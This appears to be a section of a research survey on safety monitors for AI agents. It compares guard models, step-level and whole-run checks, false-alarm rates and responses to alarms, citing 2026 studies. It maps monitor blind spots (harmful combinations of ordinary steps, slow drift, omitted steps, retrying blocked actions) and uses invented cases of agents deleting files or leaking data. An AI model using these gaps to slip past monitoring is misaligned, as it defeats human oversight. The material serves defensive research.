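A guard model is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Most guards were built for chat messages, and they do poorly on agents' runs. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a guard trained on synthetic runs with tool calls. It counts a run as unsafe if any step is unsafe. On the original ATBench, a set of 500 runs, half of them unsafe, the guard's smallest version detected 95.6% of the unsafe runs and flagged 10% of the safe ones. LlamaGuard3, a guard for chat, flagged no safe runs but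 detected only 6.8% of the unsafe ones.

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 guards on more than 1,000 runs covering 12 kinds of risk. General-purpose language models did better than specialized safety guards. A guard's performance was closely related to its skill with structured data, such as the format of tool calls, and almost unrelated to how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Detection improved later in a run, when the guards had more of the agent's behavior to analyze.

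Jiao and Anderson examined 180 pairs of TraceSafe runs to find out why the guards failed. The runs in each pair have the same messages and final action, and differ only in the description of the tool that the agent calls. In the unsafe run, the description lacks information needed to use the tool properly. Three guards' verdicts did no better than chance at ranking the unsafe run above the safe one.

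The guards' internal activations did contain the difference. Jiao and Anderson averaged the difference in activations between unsafe and safe runs and used it to rank held-out pairs. This ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guards and 98% in general-purpose models. When they made the same change to a tool that the agent never called, accuracy in one of the general-purpose models was 54%, close to chance. The signal therefore depends on the tool's role in the run.

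The TACIT detector fits a small classifier to the activations of a language model as it reads a transcript. It doesn't need the agent's own activations, so it can also classify transcripts from agents whose internals are secret. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, over six benchmarks. TACIT is the only method in the table that was trained on these benchmarks.

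| Detector | Benchmarks that TACIT trained on | Each benchmark left out of TACIT's training in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (chat guard) | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| LlamaGuard3 (chat guard) | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, one layer | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

TACIT's lead over AgentDoG shrinks from 24 points to less than 5 on benchmarks TACIT wasn't trained on. With Llama 3.1 as the underlying model, the one-layer version of TACIT falls to 58.3, below AgentDoG. AgentDoG has a similar weakness: its accuracy was 93% on the original ATBench, which came from the same process as its training data, but Jiao and Anderson measured a macro-F1 of 63.3 on a later 1,000-run version. Both kinds of detector depend heavily on labeled examples of similar harms.

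Some companies give a trajectory-level monitor much more information than Claude Code's classifier receives. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents receives the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool outputs. Employees see only the interactions that appear problematic.

### Judging each step or the whole run

A guard that is good at judging finished runs may be poor at judging the next action. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, measured both:

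| Guard | Accuracy on finished runs | Accuracy on single actions before execution |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |

The two columns use different benchmarks, so only the ranking of the guards within each column is meaningful. AgentDoG, which learned from finished runs, is better at judging whole runs, while TS-Guard is better at judging single tool calls. Mou, Xue and colleagues trained TS-Guard in *ToolSafe* to check tool calls before they run. StepGuard learned both tasks, partly from pairs of runs that are identical up to one risky step. In live tests, it cut the rate of successful attacks by 77% and lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by 2.8 percentage points.

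*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compares the two approaches on the same examples of models' written reasoning, some of which contain errors. Judges that read the whole text missed 38% of the faulty examples, while judges that had to decide after each step, without seeing what came next, missed 42%. The paper's averages imply nearly equal rates of false alarms (sound examples wrongly flagged), at 34% and 35%. But weak models had much more trouble judging step by step, and individual models' false-alarm rates on that task ranged from 3% to 82%.

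A monitor that judges each action separately has many chances to raise a false alarm. Anthropic reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action. At that rate, a run with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, if errors are independent.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) compared monitors on runs where the violation usually came from a sequence of ordinary steps. A language-model agent completed 357 runs across 40 simulated tasks. Their own monitor keeps a running summary of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The monitor uses earlier runs of the same type of task to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. The test set had 38 runs with violations and 34 without.

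| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% | Under 0.01 ms |
| Language model, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% | 588 ms |
| Language model, with the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% | 646 ms |
| Running summary | 94.7% | 11.8% | Under 0.01 ms |

The running summary also gave 3.7 steps of warning on average. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the type of task almost determined the outcome. All of the communication runs and 80% of the data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3–4% of the technical ones. Flagging every communication and data-handling run without reading it would catch 97% of the violations in the full set of 357 runs and flag 12% of the safe runs. The labels also came mostly from fixed rules about tools and files, which are similar to the monitor's and don't cover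 the content of emails.

*SciTrace* (2026) tested a monitor for scientific agents on 80 cases where the harm came from a combination of steps. The monitor detected 63 of them, or 79%. The detection rate ranged from 64% in information science to 83% in biology and medicine.

Delay depends on how often the monitor runs. Jiao and Anderson timed one verdict on a complete run at 40 milliseconds for TACIT, 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard. Dhodapkar and Pishori's language-model judge took 588 milliseconds per step, or about five seconds for an average run of 8.3 steps. A trajectory guard can also run after every step, but it must then reread a transcript that keeps growing. For 100 steps of 500 tokens each, one final check reads 50,000 tokens, while checking after every step reads about 2.5 million. Storing the model's work on earlier text avoids most of the repetition.

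A single check at the end of a run takes less compute but may come too late to prevent harm. *ATBench* (2026) labels only complete runs, so a good score on it doesn't show that a guard could have stopped the harm.

### Four cases

The table compares the checks on four invented cases, assuming each check works as intended and the support test uses a fixed log.

| Case | Action-level monitor | Trajectory guard | Support test |
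|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful action | Fires, if it has the relevant rule | Fires, if it has the relevant rule | Silent |
| Novel harmless action | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Harmful combination of familiar steps | Silent, unless it receives the earlier steps | Fires | Fires only if it tests combinations |
| Slow drift | Usually silent | Usually silent within each run | Fires once the change is large enough |

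If an office agent deletes colleagues' files whenever it tidies a shared folder, and the log contains 300 such runs, the support test has plenty of evidence about the deletion and does not flag it. A monitor of single actions can flag the first deletion, but the permission checkers in Yang and colleagues' study usually missed this kind of action until someone stated the rule. If the log recorded which runs led to complaints, it could also show that the deletions were harmful, but using it that way would be harm detection rather than a support test.

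An agent might take a harmless action that is new to it, such as saving a chart in a file format it has never used. The support test flags the action because the log has no examples of it. A monitor should not flag it, because it is harmless, but monitors can also raise false alarms on unfamiliar actions that their training didn't cover.

When the office agent reads the confidential file and then emails an outsider, each step is familiar but the combination is harmful. A monitor that receives only the email has no basis for flagging it. Claude Code's classifier also receives earlier tool calls, so it could in principle detect the connection even though it judges one action at a time. A support test on single actions passes both steps, and a test on whole sequences would reject this run along with most ordinary ones.

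Dhodapkar and Pishori's summary is a compromise. Like the flag that fixes the office log, it records that the agent has read something sensitive. It has only 60 possible states, so a modest log can cover the common ones. But a support test using this summary would catch only combinations involving the three things it tracks.

Harm can also come from a missing step. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that guards mostly look for forbidden actions. If an agent cancels an order and never tells the customer, none of its actions is forbidden. A support test on sequences could detect the missing message if every recorded cancellation included one, whereas a test of single actions could not.

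A support test can catch slow drift that a monitor of single actions misses. For example, a customer-service agent's refunds might average $40, with 1% above $60, and the average might then rise by $1 a week. No single refund looks wrong, and a monitor with a $500 limit raises no alert for years. A support test against the original log starts to flag the average refund after about 20 weeks. But if the company replaces the log every week with the last four weeks of runs, the reference average stays within a few dollars of the current one, and the test never flags a typical refund. The log therefore has to stay fixed until someone has checked that the new behavior is acceptable.

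*Recursive Governance* (2026) simulates a monitor that compares 100 recent runs of each agent with its behavior at approval. The monitor flagged all seven agents with artificially shifted behavior and none of the other ten. But the shifted agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold, so the simulation is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect small or gradual changes.

### How many alarms are real

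Benchmarks often contain about as many unsafe runs as safe ones, but in ordinary use harmful runs are much rarer. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 runs are harmful. A test catches 8 of them and also flags 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500 false alarms. Only 8 of the roughly 508 alarms are real, or 1.6%. If a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm, review takes more than ten hours for each harmful run caught.

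AgentDoG's results look much better on the original ATBench, where 90.5% of its alarms were correct. But at the invented example's rate of harm, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 real ones, so about 1% of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be real, the test would need a false-alarm rate of 0.08%.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only when two checks agree. If a second check also caught 80% of harmful runs and flagged 5% of the rest, and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 20% of the joint alarms would be real. Together they would catch between 6 and 7 of the 10 harmful runs. A support test and a harm monitor use different evidence, which makes independence more plausible. But requiring both to fire would miss every familiar harm, because the support test never flags those. The support test is therefore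 better used to decide how much further checking a run gets than to suppress a monitor's alarm.

### What to do after an alarm

How much a false alarm disrupts a run depends on how the system responds to alarms. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Without this limit, an agent could keep trying variations until one got through.

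People often fail to refuse dangerous actions when asked for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

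The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Its usage data are consistent with that result, however. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently consider some requests carefully. If nearly all of a support test's alarms were false, reviewers would probably learn to approve without reading. The test should therefore trigger review rarely, and for decisions that a person can understand.

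The right response also changes during a run. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each harmful run: the first step where the risk is visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step where intervening would still prevent the harm. It trains a guard to let the agent continue before the first point, ask a question between the first and second, and stop the agent from the second point on. At the last point, asking scores as badly as letting the agent continue. Averaged over five benchmarks, the guard's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 53 percentage points, compared with 46 for the best earlier open guard.

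A support alarm doesn't mean that anything is wrong, so stopping the run is often too strong a response. Stopping can also do harm, for instance halfway through moving a database. More scrutiny is usually the better first step. *AgentTrust* (2026) includes a "review" verdict, which passes an action to a person or to a second automated check. A company could use its slow, expensive monitor only on runs outside the support and a cheap one on the rest.

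How much scrutiny an unfamiliar action needs depends mainly on whether someone can undo it. The office agent can rename a file in an unusual way, and the result adds evidence to the log. But it needs evidence before it sends an unusual email to 5,000 customers. It could rehearse the action in a sandbox, ask the user, or return to a method that the log covers. Anthropic similarly has the classifier check for unsaved work before commands that might discard it, and designs the classifier never to approve sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

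### When to trust a harm monitor

A harm monitor is a model with a limited training set, and a support test can check whether a run resembles that set. In *Parallax* (2026), the strictest configuration blocked 18 of 50 legitimate agent actions. In 14 of those cases, a classifier had labeled ordinary file changes, emails and web requests as prompt injections, with a confidence of 1.00. The classifier had been trained on the text of prompt injections and not on agents' actions. The default configuration sends the types of action that the classifier tends to misjudge to a second evaluator instead, and it blocked none of the 50. This is a crude support rule, since it bypasses the classifier on inputs that its training didn't cover.

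The reference data for such a test are the runs that the monitor learned from, not the agent's log. An invoice agent may have thousands of recorded runs while its monitor has never seen an invoice. A combined system could respond as follows:

| | Resembles the monitor's training data | Doesn't resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reports harm | Block the action | Hold the action and get a second opinion |
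| Monitor reports no harm | Continue | Treat it as no verdict, and check further if the action is irreversible |

TACIT scored much lower on benchmarks left out of its training, which suggests that a "safe" verdict is much less reliable on unfamiliar runs. None of these studies tested whether a support score could identify the individual runs on which the verdict is wrong.

A guard can also misjudge a familiar run. In the TraceSafe pairs that the guards got wrong, the two runs differ only in one tool's description, so they would score as equally familiar on most measures of similarity. A support test would then have sent both to the guards as cases they could handle.
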